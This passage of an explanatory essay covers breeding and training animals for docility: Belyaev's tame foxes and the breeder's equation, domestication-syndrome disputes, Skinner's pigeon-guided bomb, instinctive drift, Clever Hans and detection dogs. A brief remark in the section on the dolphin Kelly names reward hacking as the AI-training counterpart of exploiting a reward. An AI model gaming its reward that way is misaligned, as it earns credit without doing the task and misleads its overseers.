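where $p$ is the fraction that breeds, $z$ is the cut-off and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve there. Trut's group typically let no more than 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed. For the top 5 per cent, $i$ is 0.103 / 0.05, or 2.06. For the top 20 per cent, it is 0.280 / 0.20, or 1.40. A cub gets half its genes from each parent, so the intensity that counts is the average of the two, 1.73. The predicted response is then

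$$R = 0.35 \times 1.73 \approx 0.6$$

standard deviations a generation. After ten generations, the average fox would be six standard deviations tamer than the average founder. A fox that tame would turn up about once in a billion among the founders, which is how selection can produce behaviour nobody has seen before without any new mutation. It gathers into one animal many small genetic differences that were scattered across the population.

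The calculation is highly idealised. It assumes that breeders rank the animals on a continuous score and select strictly by rank, that tame foxes raise as many young as the others, and that heritability stays constant, although selection reduces genetic variation. Trut's 35 per cent may include genetic effects that do not pass reliably to offspring, in which case 0.35 is too high. Her breeding shares describe the years just before 1999, not the beginning, but this matters little because Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, give the share selected as about the tamest 10 per cent, and selecting the top tenth of both sexes gives an intensity of 1.75.

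### Forty years of farm foxes

Dmitry Belyaev, the geneticist who began the fox experiment, had lost his job as head of a fur-breeding department in Moscow in 1948 because he stood by genetics when official Soviet biology rejected it. He later moved to Novosibirsk in Siberia. According to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*, he passed off the work as an effort to improve fur farming.

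Belyaev wanted to explain why domestic mammals of very different kinds tend to share features that their wild relatives lack, such as white patches, floppy ears, curled tails and breeding outside a fixed season. Darwin had observed this pattern, which biologists now call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that people had selected only for tameness and that the other features were side effects, because the genes that govern fear also influence how an embryo develops.

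Belyaev started the main experiment in 1959 with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Trut, who ran the breeding, says these animals were already tamer than wild foxes. In an earlier pilot project, researchers had tested about a hundred foxes a year and bred from the dozen or so calmest. Trut brought a dozen calm foxes from that project to the main experiment.

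The staff did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people to short, timed sessions, so that any change in temperament would come from breeding. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke and hold it. The pup took this test once in a cage and once loose in an enclosure with other pups, where it could choose between a person and another fox. Staff repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old, then assigned it to one of three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit. Class II foxes tolerated handling but showed no friendliness. Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at the experimenter. In the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for pups that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

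Trut gives the elite share for the tenth and twentieth generations and for the late 1990s. The earlier figures come from Trut's own popular account in Scientific American, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*. The last column of the table starts from the sixth generation's 2 per cent and raises the average by 0.6 standard deviations each generation, as the breeder's equation predicts.

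| Generation | Elite foxes observed | Elite foxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 2% (starting point) |
| 7 | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |
| 20 | 35% | nearly all |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% | nearly all |

The prediction holds for one generation and then fails. Between the tenth and twentieth generations, the foxes' average moved by only about 0.05 standard deviations a generation, less than a tenth of the textbook rate. One likely reason is that Trut's group kept crossing its foxes with ordinary farm foxes to avoid inbreeding, which brought back genes for fear. Another is that by the tenth generation there were almost enough elite foxes to fill every breeding place, and breeders using only four classes couldn't tell a very tame elite fox from a barely elite one. But that explains only part of the shortfall, since picking at random from the top 35 per cent should still yield nearly 0.4 standard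 deviations a generation. A third possible reason is that the heritability estimate was for defensive behaviour in ordinary farm foxes, and eagerness for human company may be less heritable.

Even at the slower pace, this was a large change to make in forty years with 45,000 foxes. Several foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time, and all of them came back.

### How the foxes' bodies changed

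The tame foxes had a weaker stress response. The adrenal glands release corticosteroids, hormones that help an animal cope with danger. After 12 generations, the resting level of these hormones in the tame line had fallen to slightly more than half that of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. The tame foxes' brains also contained more serotonin, a chemical messenger that helps inhibit aggression.

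Breeding foxes for tameness also changed the timing of their early development. An ordinary farm fox begins to show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks old, but a fox from the tame line does so at nine weeks or later. The tame fox also starts to hear two days earlier and opens its eyes a day earlier. It therefore has several more weeks in which people can become part of its normal surroundings. Guard-dog puppies learn to accept sheep in a similar window, which breeding for tameness appears to have widened in the foxes. Breeding and early handling reinforce each other partly because the selected pup is calmer to begin with and has longer to get used to people.

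No single gene accounts for any of this. Simpson describes a comparison of the pituitary, the gland that signals the adrenals, in the tame foxes and in a separate line that the Novosibirsk group bred for aggression. Of 18,940 genes active in the gland, 346 were more active in one line than in the other. Tame foxes had less of the signalling hormone in their blood, but the gene for making it was equally active in both lines. The lines may differ in how the gland releases the hormone.

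The features that interested Belyaev also appeared: white patches, floppy ears and rolled tails in the eighth to tenth generations, and shorter legs and tails after fifteen to twenty generations. Most stayed uncommon, and some occurred in a few foxes in ten thousand.

### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

Belyaev started with farmed foxes, although in the popular version of the story he turned wild foxes into something like dogs within ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the animals to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton set up the first fox farm in 1887. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the trade, supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. Researchers tested the maternal DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment, and all of it matched Canadian lineages.

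By 1959, people had been breeding these foxes for about seventy years, longer than the fifty that some accounts give. The Canadian farmers had good reason to favour calm animals, because most captive foxes would not breed and mothers often ate their young. A 1922 photograph shows Frank with a silver fox resting in his arms. In another old photograph from Canada, an adult fox with white patches and one floppy ear seems at ease with its handler.

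Lord and colleagues argue that this undercuts Belyaev's explanation. To count as part of a domestication syndrome, they say, a trait must appear or spread when selection for tameness begins, must be more common in the selected animals, and must be most likely to occur in the tamest individuals. They found no species in which any trait met all three criteria. In the Siberian foxes, white patches occurred in 12 per cent of the tame line and 1 per cent of the unselected line, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. These differences are large, but with so few founders, chance alone could have made a rare gene common in one line. The difference for late-rising ears was trivial, at 0.23 per cent of the tame line and 0.17 per cent of the unselected line. They found no data on whether the tamest individuals were the most likely to have any of these traits.

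The tameness scores may also have been biased, because the staff who scored the foxes knew which physical traits Belyaev expected and could see any white patches as they worked.

Skull measurements support the critics. In *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) compared 73 skulls from tame foxes, unselected farm foxes, and wild foxes from the region the farm stock came from. The tame and unselected foxes barely differed from each other, but both differed from the wild foxes by almost three times as much. The wild foxes also had braincases about 7 per cent larger for their size. So the head shape credited to Belyaev's selection was mostly there before he started, although most of the wild skulls date from before 1900 and wild foxes may have changed since.

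The main result still holds for anyone who wants a docile animal. Kukekova (2012) points out that after more than a century in captivity, most farm foxes still met people with fear and aggression, and they became reliably friendly only where someone bred them for it. But the Canadian history does change how quickly a breeder should expect results, because Belyaev was selecting among animals that already varied in friendliness. Selection also requires animals that will breed in captivity, and Belyaev had much less success with wild-caught river otters. Only eight of the 50 contributed young to the next generation, and the project ended.

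### Competing explanations of the domestication syndrome

Critics and defenders agree that selection made the foxes tamer, but they disagree about whether domestic animals look alike and, if so, why. The answer determines whether someone who breeds animals only for docility should expect other traits to change too.

The best-known genetic explanation concerns the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo that travel through the body and give rise to pigment cells, parts of the skull and ears, and part of the adrenal glands. Selection for tameness may favour animals with slightly fewer or slower neural crest cells, which could cause weaker stress responses as well as white patches, floppy ears and short jaws. Genome studies have found signs of selection on neural crest genes in dogs, cats, horses and other domestic animals. But these cells help build so much of the body that almost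 any strong selection is likely to affect some of their genes.

*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) proposes that the syndrome arises because captivity disrupts the conditions under which wild animals reproduce, so no common genetic mechanism is needed to explain it. Males no longer have to win fights against rivals or be chosen by females to breed. Food is steadier and there are fewer predators. Mothers carry and raise their young under the stress of confinement. Different species under the same new pressures would tend to change in similar ways, as unrelated animals on islands do.

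Shilton and colleagues note that the foxes bred for fearful aggression also developed white patches and altered stress hormones. This finding fits Gleeson and Wilson's explanation better than Belyaev's. If white patches came with tameness, the least tame line should have been the least likely to develop them. People caged the foxes and chose their mates in both lines, so reproductive disruption could explain the patches in each. Chance could also explain them, because so few foxes founded the lines.

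Several researchers defended the syndrome against Lord and colleagues. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, made probably the neatest reply, which is that finding tameness and white patches together in the Canadian foxes can't disprove a theory that says they go together. This reply isn't decisive, because the Canadian farmers deliberately bred for white markings and unusual coats as well as calmness. The traits could have occurred together simply because farmers wanted both.

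Wright and colleagues accept in *Defining the domestication syndrome* that there is little evidence that one set of genes causes all the traits, but they think that the three tests are too strict and that there is still a small core of shared traits. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that there is still too little data to show such a core.

The most useful evidence would come from individual animals, and the existing evidence suggests that docility and physical traits are not tightly linked. When researchers mapped the genes for white spotting and low fear in rats bred for tameness, the two traits were not inherited together. Platzer, Gunter and Feuerbacher (2023), in *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs*, compared coat colour with a urine measure of stress hormone in 208 shelter dogs and found no relationship. The study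 was small and reused old data, and shelter dogs are a varied group. Still, a breeder who selects only for docility has no firm grounds to expect floppy ears, and floppy ears are not evidence that an animal is docile.

### What horse genomes show about temperament

Nobody recorded how Bronze Age herders chose their horses, but ancient DNA preserves some of the effect. If a gene variant became common faster than chance would allow, the animals that carried it were leaving more young. Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such variants in ancient horse genomes from a long span of time. They found selection near the gene *ZFPM1* from about 3000 BCE, and much stronger selection at another gene, *GSDMC*, from about 2700 BCE. Evidence largely from mice suggests that *ZFPM1* affects fear and anxiety. *GSDMC* affects the back and movement, and the favored variant may have let horses carry a rider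 for longer with less pain.

On this evidence, people first favoured horses that were easier to be near, and only later horses that were better to ride. That order makes sense, because a strong back is of little use if people can't approach the horse. But one gene accounts for only a small part of a horse's temperament. If horses resemble foxes, most of the difference between calm and nervous horses comes from many genes, each with an effect too small for a scan like this to detect.

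The dates bear on the dispute over when riding began. Librado and colleagues find that from about 2200 BCE herders mated closely related horses and shortened the time between generations by breeding from younger animals. They also find that these herders' horses then replaced nearly every local population in Eurasia. In the geneticists' view, horses became a widespread means of transport only after breeding had made them calmer and tougher.

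In their 2026 reply, Anthony and colleagues suggest that handling came first and the calmer temperament was an adaptation to it. They also note that the herds at Botai, more than a thousand years earlier, show the same shortening of generations, which Librado and colleagues accept as a sign of husbandry there. And the gene for tobiano, a bold white-spotted coat known only from domestic horses, existed in both Kazakhstan and Germany before 3100 BCE.

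Anthony and colleagues make the stronger case about handling. Selection for calm behaviour around people could hardly have begun about 3000 BCE unless people were already close to the horses and influencing which of them bred. These people need not have been riding, because a herder who milks mares or drives them to winter pasture needs calm animals as much as a rider does. Part of the genetic case against riders having joined the great migrations from the steppe into Europe around that time rests on four horses from a single ritual site in Germany. Another team reanalysed those horses and warned against any firm conclusion, but Librado and colleagues ran that team's method themselves and kept their original view.

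### Why nobody bred a docile elephant

The breeder's equation gives the change per generation, but people pay for feed by the year. Dividing that change by the length of a generation in years shows how slowly an elephant breeder would have made progress. The figures for horses and elephants below come from ACOUP's *Collections*, a historian's blog whose account of elephant biology relies on the ecologist Raman Sukumar.

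| | Age at maturity | Pregnancy | Shortest generation | Time for 6 generations | Time for 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm fox | 8 months | under 2 months | 1 year | 6 years | 20 years |
| Horse | about 4 years | 11 months | about 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| Elephant | about 17 years | 18–22 months | about 19 years | 115 years | 380 years |

The first elite foxes appeared in the sixth generation. Six generations of elephants would have taken a king more than a century to breed, even with the same success. He would also have had to feed the elephants that weren't docile enough, and a big male eats perhaps 15 to 30 times as much as a stabled horse.

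An elephant breeder also has fewer young to choose from than a fox breeder. A vixen has four or five pups a year, so a farmer can reject four daughters in five and still maintain numbers. A cow elephant does not usually mate again until her calf is weaned at four or five years old, which puts births about six years apart. If she raises five calves in her life and half are female, the breeder has to keep two daughters in every five to maintain numbers. Selection on the cows would then have an intensity of just under 1.0, compared with 1.4 for the vixens. The breeder can still be strict about bulls, so the shortage of calves is a smaller obstacle than time.

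Elephants breed poorly in captivity, as Belyaev's otters did. The Seleucids, who ruled much of the Near East after Alexander, may have tried to breed them at their base at Apamea in Syria, but they kept importing elephants from India. According to ACOUP, no ancient state is known to have had a self-sustaining breeding programme.

People instead caught grown elephants from the wild, so the parents of each new generation were animals that no one had chosen. The selection differential was zero, so selection did not make later generations more docile, however carefully drivers picked the calmest captives. The same is true of any population whose breeding people no longer control, which is one reason feral animals can be hard to handle.

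### What breeding for docility achieved

Breeding lowers the average level of fear and aggression, but individuals still vary. After more than thirty generations of severe selection, between a fifth and a third of Trut's foxes still fell short of the elite class. Some were in Class III, the class for foxes that fled or bit, although by then even these would take food from a person's hand. Someone who buys a horse from a quiet bloodline is more likely to get a quiet horse, but still has to check the temperament of that particular animal.

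Breeding animals to be docile seems to leave their underlying drives in place. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, concludes that domestication mostly changes how strong a stimulus must be to trigger a behaviour, and rarely removes the behaviour. Red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, became calmer and more sociable when researchers bred them for low fear of people, but they were still as keen to perch and bathe in dust. Domestic sows still try to build nests. A cavalry horse can stand quietly through noise that would scatter a wild herd, but it can still bolt if something frightens it enough. Docility therefore makes emergencies less frequent but doesn't rule them out. Whether the same would hold for AI systems selected for good behaviour is a separate question.

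Animals bred to be docile towards people are also not necessarily gentle with each other. When Trut's group tested tame fox pups together, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. The breeding had changed how the foxes treated people, which was the only behaviour the breeders had scored.

Breeding also produces unintended traits, and most of the harmful ones come from selection for looks or performance. Fur farmers on Prince Edward Island noticed that when they crossed two white-marked foxes, some of the pups held their heads askew, and Belyaev later saw the same thing in Siberia. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs wanted flat faces and shortened the skull without shrinking the soft tissue inside it to match, so many of these dogs have narrow nostrils and a palate that partly blocks the throat. They struggle for breath after mild exercise and overheat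 easily because a dog cools itself by panting, so most of them would be unable to do a day's herding.

Breeders' preference for heavy muscle in American Quarter Horses helped spread a mutation in the gene *SCN4A*. The mutation causes attacks of trembling and weakness in which a horse may collapse, endangering its rider. *Integrative Advances in Equine Genomics From Reference Assemblies to Evolutionary History* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists a test for mutations in this gene among the tools now available to breeders. They can use it to avoid breeding from carriers, but such a test is possible only after someone has recognised the disease and found its cause.

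The breeder's equation applies equally to breeding animals to be more aggressive or nervous. Researchers in Novosibirsk bred the aggressive foxes by the same methods as the tame ones, with the scoring reversed. Rats have also been bred into tame and aggressive lines, over 64 generations. Lord and colleagues cite a line of dogs that breeders made more nervous in three generations, starting from nervous parents. Spanish ranchers test young cows of the fighting breed for how readily they charge, and keep the fiercest as mothers of the next bulls.

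## Training animals and the limits of training

A breeder can supply a calm puppy, but someone has to train it to sit when it smells explosives. People have trained working animals with reward and punishment for thousands of years, and in the 1930s and 1940s psychologists turned training with rewards into an explicit procedure. The procedure works on a very wide range of species, and the ways it fails are fairly well documented.

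### Reward training step by step

Reinforcement means following a behaviour with something that makes the animal do it more often, usually food. The food has to come at once, or the animal may connect it with whatever it did next. A complicated behaviour may never happen on its own, so the trainer uses shaping, which means rewarding a rough approximation, then only closer ones, until the animal does the whole thing. To teach the animal a cue, the trainer rewards the behaviour only after a signal such as a light or a word, and the animal gradually stops doing it at other times.

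Keller and Marian Breland, who had worked with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, trained animals commercially in Arkansas. One of their exhibits was a hen that served customers. When a light came on, she pulled a rubber loop, which released a plastic capsule with a toy inside. The capsule rolled down a slide, and she pecked it off the end to the customer. Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, describe training the end of this routine first:

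1. The trainer places a capsule on the slide, where it stays still, and the hen gets food for pecking it off. This is where shaping comes in. A trainer can reward a hen for approaching the capsule, then for touching it, and finally only for pecks that knock it off.
2. Once she does this reliably, the trainer teaches her to pull the loop.
3. The trainer makes the light the cue, so that pulling the loop pays only when the light is on.
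4. The loop now releases a capsule, which rolls down to the hen, and she pecks it off and eats.

Each new step leads to one that the hen already knows will pay. Most hens learned the routine quickly.

Trainers can then give food less often. If the food comes after an unpredictable number of responses, the animal will keep working through a long stretch without any, because it has been through such stretches before.

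### Pigeons that steered a bomb

Skinner's *Pigeons in a Pelican* describes his attempt to use this procedure to guide weapons in the Second World War. In his first apparatus, from 1940, a harnessed pigeon steered a moving hoist towards a bull's-eye by turning its head. Pigeons could do this, but they responded too late to small movements of a distant target. Skinner's group therefore changed the task so that the pigeon earned grain by pecking an image of the target, which a lens projected onto a translucent plate. Pigeons already peck for food, so the new task required much less unfamiliar behaviour.

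The food company General Mills paid for the early development, and in June 1943 the US Office of Scientific Research and Development gave it a modest contract. The weapon was the Pelican, a gliding bomb with movable wings. Four air valves rested against the edges of the plate, and each peck jolted them open for a moment. All four let in the same amount of air when the image was central, but if it moved even a quarter of an inch off centre, one side let in more, and the difference steered the bomb back.

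The pigeons did very well in tests. They learned to ignore patches that stood for clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and they kept pecking through pistol shots, vibration and changes of air pressure. One kept on target at a street crossing on an aerial map for five minutes, though a pause of a second or two would have lost it. The U.S. Army's *its a bird its a plane* quotes a report that all 64 birds in one class passed.

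Skinner still wanted insurance against a bird that paused, so the nose of the bomb held three pigeons, each with its own lens and plate. If each bird is on target at a given moment with probability $p$, and the birds err independently, at least two of the three are on target with probability

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration, $P$ is 0.972. For the majority of a seven-bird unit, which Skinner also considered, it is 0.997. Both results assume that the birds make errors independently, but a cloud that hid the target would make them all fail at once. Skinner's group also worked out how to punish a bird that disagreed with the other two. This would stop the birds from steering towards different ships, but it would also make them more likely to be wrong together.

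The government office refused to extend the contract in January 1944, and Skinner asked for another hearing. One specialist calculated that the pigeons' signal would make the bomb swing wildly and lose its target. Another had watched pigeons control a simulator without this problem. Skinner's team then opened a box to show the committee a live pigeon, which pecked perfectly even though it had spent 35 hours in its harness and faced a bright room full of strangers. Skinner thought this lost him the case, because seeing the bird reminded everyone how odd the proposal was. The official reason was that the work would delay projects with more immediate promise.

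The main account of that meeting is Skinner's, and he had a grievance. But according to MIT Technology Review, the rival electronic guidance that engineers were developing for the Pelican was still unreliable after hundreds of test flights. Every pigeon test that Skinner reports, however, took place on the ground. The US Navy later revived the idea and found that a single pigeon sometimes lost the target but tracked surprisingly well. Skinner had also kept 30 of the wartime birds, and after six years without practice they still struck the right target immediately.

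Project Pigeon used reward training under nearly ideal conditions, which few working animals have in their jobs. The harness left the bird little else to do, the picture on the plate looked the same in use as in training, and the response was pecking, which pigeons do all day.

### Inborn behaviour returns

Both Brelands had worked on Project Pigeon, and their business then trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Their first report on the business, in 1951, was wholly optimistic, but ten years later they published a list of failures.

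The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to pick up coins and put them in a metal box. It easily learned to pick up one coin but had trouble letting go, and would rub the coin against the inside of the box and pull it out again. When the Brelands required two coins at a time, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing grew worse even though it earned the raccoon no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

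For weeks, pigs carried large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" quickly and neatly. Then one pig after another slowed down. A pig would drop the coin, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it was no longer earning enough to eat. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them hungrier strengthened the behaviour.

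They called this instinctive drift. A trained response gives way to inborn behaviour, even when that delays the reward or loses it. The inborn behaviour was always one the species uses to get food. Raccoons rub crayfish, which may remove the shell, and pigs root. About a fifth of the hens in the capsule exhibit began dragging capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor, much as a hen breaks open a seed pod, but almost never while the capsules stayed still.

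Psychologists later proposed, more specifically, that when a coin regularly comes before food, the animal starts to treat the coin like food. This would explain why practice and hunger made the problem worse. Every successful delivery strengthened the link between the coin and eating.

The Brelands picked their examples, had no comparison groups and gave few numbers, so their evidence is not experimental in the usual sense. But they earned their living from animals that performed on demand, which gave them a strong reason to make the training work. Some of Skinner's followers saw the paper as a desertion. In an interview on CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalled that Skinner did too at first, but that they later made up. The Brelands had not given up on reward training, but they had concluded that a trainer must also know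 how the species lives.

In practice, the Brelands changed the job or put up a barrier. Hens that played a miniature baseball game chased the ball wildly when someone removed their cage to take photographs, so the Brelands put the cage back. In another exhibit, more than half the hens scratched at a platform they only had to stand on, so the Brelands turned the scratching into a "dancing chicken" act. Coppinger and Feinstein also used a barrier, penning guard-dog puppies that had begun to chase sheep.

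### Animals learn a different cue

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew it and usually wrong otherwise. He also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that they unknowingly leaned forward slightly as Hans began to tap and straightened a little when he reached the right number. Hans's owner had rewarded him with food for correct answers, and Hans had learned to get it by watching people, which was much easier than doing arithmetic.

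A detection dog can pick up cues in the same way, and its mistakes matter more. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer tested 18 certified teams, each with a handler and a dog trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched four church rooms twice. The researchers told the handlers that any room might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms red paper would mark a scent. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives. One room was empty, one had the paper, one had hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs, and one had both the paper and the hidden items.

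Every alert was therefore false. Handlers reported 225 in 144 searches, about one and a half per search. The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but their locations did. In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper drew more alerts than the sausage and balls did. Searches without any alert were more common in the unmarked rooms.

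The design has weaknesses. An observer recorded an alert whenever the handler reported one, so some dogs may have responded to their handlers' movements, and some handlers may have seen alerts that their dogs never gave. Handlers expected scents in all four rooms, which left no room without that expectation for comparison. And since there was nothing to find, the study is weak evidence of how often these teams find real drugs. Lit, a former detection-dog handler, told UC Davis (2011) that someone should repeat the study with cameras to look for hidden cues, and stressed that the results did not mean the teams could not work well. The safest reading is that a handler's belief can change where a team reports a scent, which is serious if police use the alert to justify searching someone.

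Training samples, like handlers, can give animals misleading cues. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes medical detection dogs whose performance suddenly dropped. Guest and colleagues traced the problem to the urine samples used in training. Someone had put a test strip into only some of them, and the dogs had been using this difference to help them choose.

A dog may also learn to work for one particular person. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, a 2018 study of nine detection dogs, the dogs found fewer targets with a second handler, and three would not work for that handler at all.

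### Training that fails in the field

The Red Army trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. Trainers fed them only beneath tanks or tracked tractors, so that hungry dogs would run under the enemy's vehicles. An upright wooden lever on the dog's back tipped over when it caught on the underside of a tank, setting off the charge.

The trials went well. Tank Archives' *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014) translates an engineer's report of July 1941 on tests held in 1939 and 1940. One dog destroyed a moving MS-1, an obsolete light tank. In all the other trials, which used dummy charges, the dogs dived under a moving tank. The Red Army was therefore already testing the dogs before the German invasion, although people often say it improvised them afterwards.

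The dogs behaved differently in battle. *The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026) compares Soviet documents with German accounts. A report that a Soviet captain apparently wrote in October 1941 describes dogs that turned round when released and tried to jump back into the Soviet trenches, with six accidents. Nine others ran about the field, terrified by the shelling. Four probably exploded near German tanks, but the captain had no proof that they destroyed any. The historian who published the report gave no archive reference, so it needs some caution, but Szewczyk's other evidence also shows dogs that could not bear explosions and returned to their handlers with live charges. The engineer's report on the trials mentions no gunfire. Armies that tried to accustom elephants to battle noise had a similar problem.

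Soviet figures credit the dogs with 304 tanks, about one for every 13 dogs. Szewczyk considers the total inflated because it includes half-tracks and other armoured vehicles, as well as the dog units' successes with grenades, petrol bottles and anti-tank rifles. The German general Erhard Raus wrote that there was no evidence of a dog destroying any German tank. He probably understated the dogs' success, since German accounts describe at least one dog exploding under a tank and another damaging an armoured vehicle. A Soviet battalion claimed twelve tanks for its dogs at Kursk in 1943, but its men could not inspect the wrecks because the Germans held the ground. Nobody has yet checked the claims against German records of vehicle losses.

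The best-known story is that the dogs had trained with Soviet diesel tanks, followed the familiar smell in battle and blew up Soviet tanks. Tank Archives rejects it because the trials used an old petrol-driven tank. That is weak evidence about how hundreds of dogs were trained later, but there is no good evidence for the diesel story either. Raus passed on reports that dogs fleeing German fire had sheltered under Soviet tanks and destroyed them. Dogs that had learned to find food under tanks had no reason to distinguish Soviet tanks from German ones. The danger is well documented, because a Soviet instruction of about March 1943 banned the dogs from any operation alongside friendly tanks.

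The same instruction estimated that a trained dog stayed ready for combat for three to four weeks, and it required at least two practice runs a week under a moving vehicle. Skinner's pigeons retained their training far longer, but they were pecking at a familiar picture, while a dog had to crawl under a machine that would frighten most animals. The dogs' job was also unusual in that a dog that did it correctly died, so no dog could rehearse the whole task or learn from having done it.

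Two certified explosives dogs sniffed an abandoned bag and did not react to the 13 kilograms of explosive inside. Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021) report in *Case Study* that the dogs' agency then tested all seven of its dogs. The dogs had trained on 30-gram samples of a similar explosive, so the bag held more than 400 times the usual amount.

| What the dogs had to find | Dogs that alerted, out of 7 |
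|---|---|
| The usual 30 g training sample, in a bag | 7 |
| The 13 kg of confiscated explosive, in a bag | 2 |
| 30 g of the confiscated explosive, in a row of boxes | 6, at least once in two tries |
| The 13 kg again, after training on 30 g of it: first try | 3 |
| Second try, after a reward or correction | 5 |
| Third try | 6 |

The two dogs that at first alerted to the 13 kilograms had also alerted to bags of newspaper, so they may have been guessing. All the dogs found the training sample in the open field, and most recognised a small amount of the confiscated explosive, so the quantity seems to have been the main obstacle, perhaps because a strong smell can differ in character from a weak one. Seven dogs from one agency is a small sample, but two practice runs with the large amount nearly solved the problem. The agency had rarely trained with so much explosive because it was dangerous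 and the rules limited it.

### Animals exploit the reward

Trainers at Marine Life Oceanarium in Mississippi gave dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from the pool. One dolphin there, Kelly, is often said to have torn up litter to earn more fish. Tim Hoffland, then the director of training, told Eveleth in *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* that Kelly noticed a large piece earned no more than a small one. He said she hid litter under a rock and brought it to the trainers in small pieces. Staff saw that she often swam straight to the bottom, and they found the pile when they drained the pool to replace some glass.

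This account rests on the memory of one man, Hoffland, who knew Kelly for about fifteen years. The pile under the rock is good evidence that she hoarded, but nobody counted the pieces and fish or recorded how the habit began. Kelly need not have planned it, since getting a whole fish for a small piece would have reinforced bringing small pieces.

Controlled experiments make Kelly's story more believable. Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory (2010), in *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?*, gave two dolphins a device that released a fish after they dropped in four weights. The dolphins had only seen divers carry one weight at a time, but when the researchers placed the weights far from the device, both dolphins began to carry several at once. In another test, each of three boxes gave a fish for a weight, but one box kept the weight. Both dolphins soon learned to leave that box until last. Kuczaj and colleagues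 warn that behaviour that looks like planning often turns out to be instinct, luck or trial and error. The dolphins in these experiments found more efficient ways to do what the researchers wanted, whereas Kelly, if Hoffland is right, earned extra fish without making the pool cleaner.

Kelly's trainers wanted a clean pool but rewarded the dolphins for the number of pieces of litter they delivered. The trainers could have based the reward on the size of each piece, or given it when the pool was clear. Researchers who train AI models call the equivalent problem reward hacking. Other trained animals probably exploit rewards in similar ways without their trainers noticing, especially when the trainer sees only what the animal delivers.

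### How programmes test their dogs

Working-dog programmes expect training to fail with some animals. They test dogs early for fearfulness, distractibility and interest in the work, and keep testing because a young puppy's behaviour only weakly predicts the adult dog's. A 2007 study by Maejima and colleagues reported that only about 30 per cent of dogs entering drug-detection training in Japan completed it. Guide dog schools generally do better, but they commonly reject between a quarter and a half of their dogs. That range is rough, partly because some schools count from birth and others from the start of formal training.

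The review *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs* divides scent detection into searching an area, locating the odour, following it to its source and alerting there. A dog with an excellent nose may still search badly, so it helps to know which part of the job a dog fails at.

Blind trials deal with the Clever Hans problem. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, a 2026 study of explosives dogs, neither the handler nor the chief operator knew which box held the target, so neither could give the answer away. The handler turned away while the dog searched. The operator watched by video and typed in the number of the box where the dog alerted. A green or red light then showed the handler whether to reward the dog.

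Programmes also certify their teams and retest them periodically. For *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) received completed questionnaires from 62 American handlers of explosives dogs. Certification was compulsory for 92 per cent, and 90 per cent trained for more than four hours a week. But 26 per cent used no formal training guide, and 44 per cent had never heard of the national standard for training and certifying these dogs. The researchers recruited mostly through social media and dog associations, so handlers less interested in standards may be under-represented.

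A certificate covers only what the examiners tested. All of Lit's teams were certified, and so were the two dogs that missed 13 kilograms of explosive. An agency would learn more by testing its dogs with quantities, places and distractions they have not met before, and with many searches where there is nothing to find. Handlers in the survey asked for much the same thing.

### What better training can fix

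Reward exploitation is the easiest of these problems to fix once someone notices it, because the trainer controls the reward. Training can also reduce failures in the field if the trainer can reproduce the conditions there. An agency can let dogs smell a large amount of explosive, even if it needs special permission. The Red Army could fire guns near its dogs, but it could not give them practice at a real attack, so it had to restrict where they worked.

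It is hard to keep dogs from learning the wrong cues, because a trainer can remove a known one, such as a test strip in a urine sample, but can't list in advance everything a dog might notice. Breeding or training dogs to ignore people would make no sense, because a sheepdog that ignored its handler would be useless. Programmes therefore have to control what the handler knows, which is easy in a trial but often impossible at a roadside, where an officer may have called for the dog because the driver seemed suspicious.

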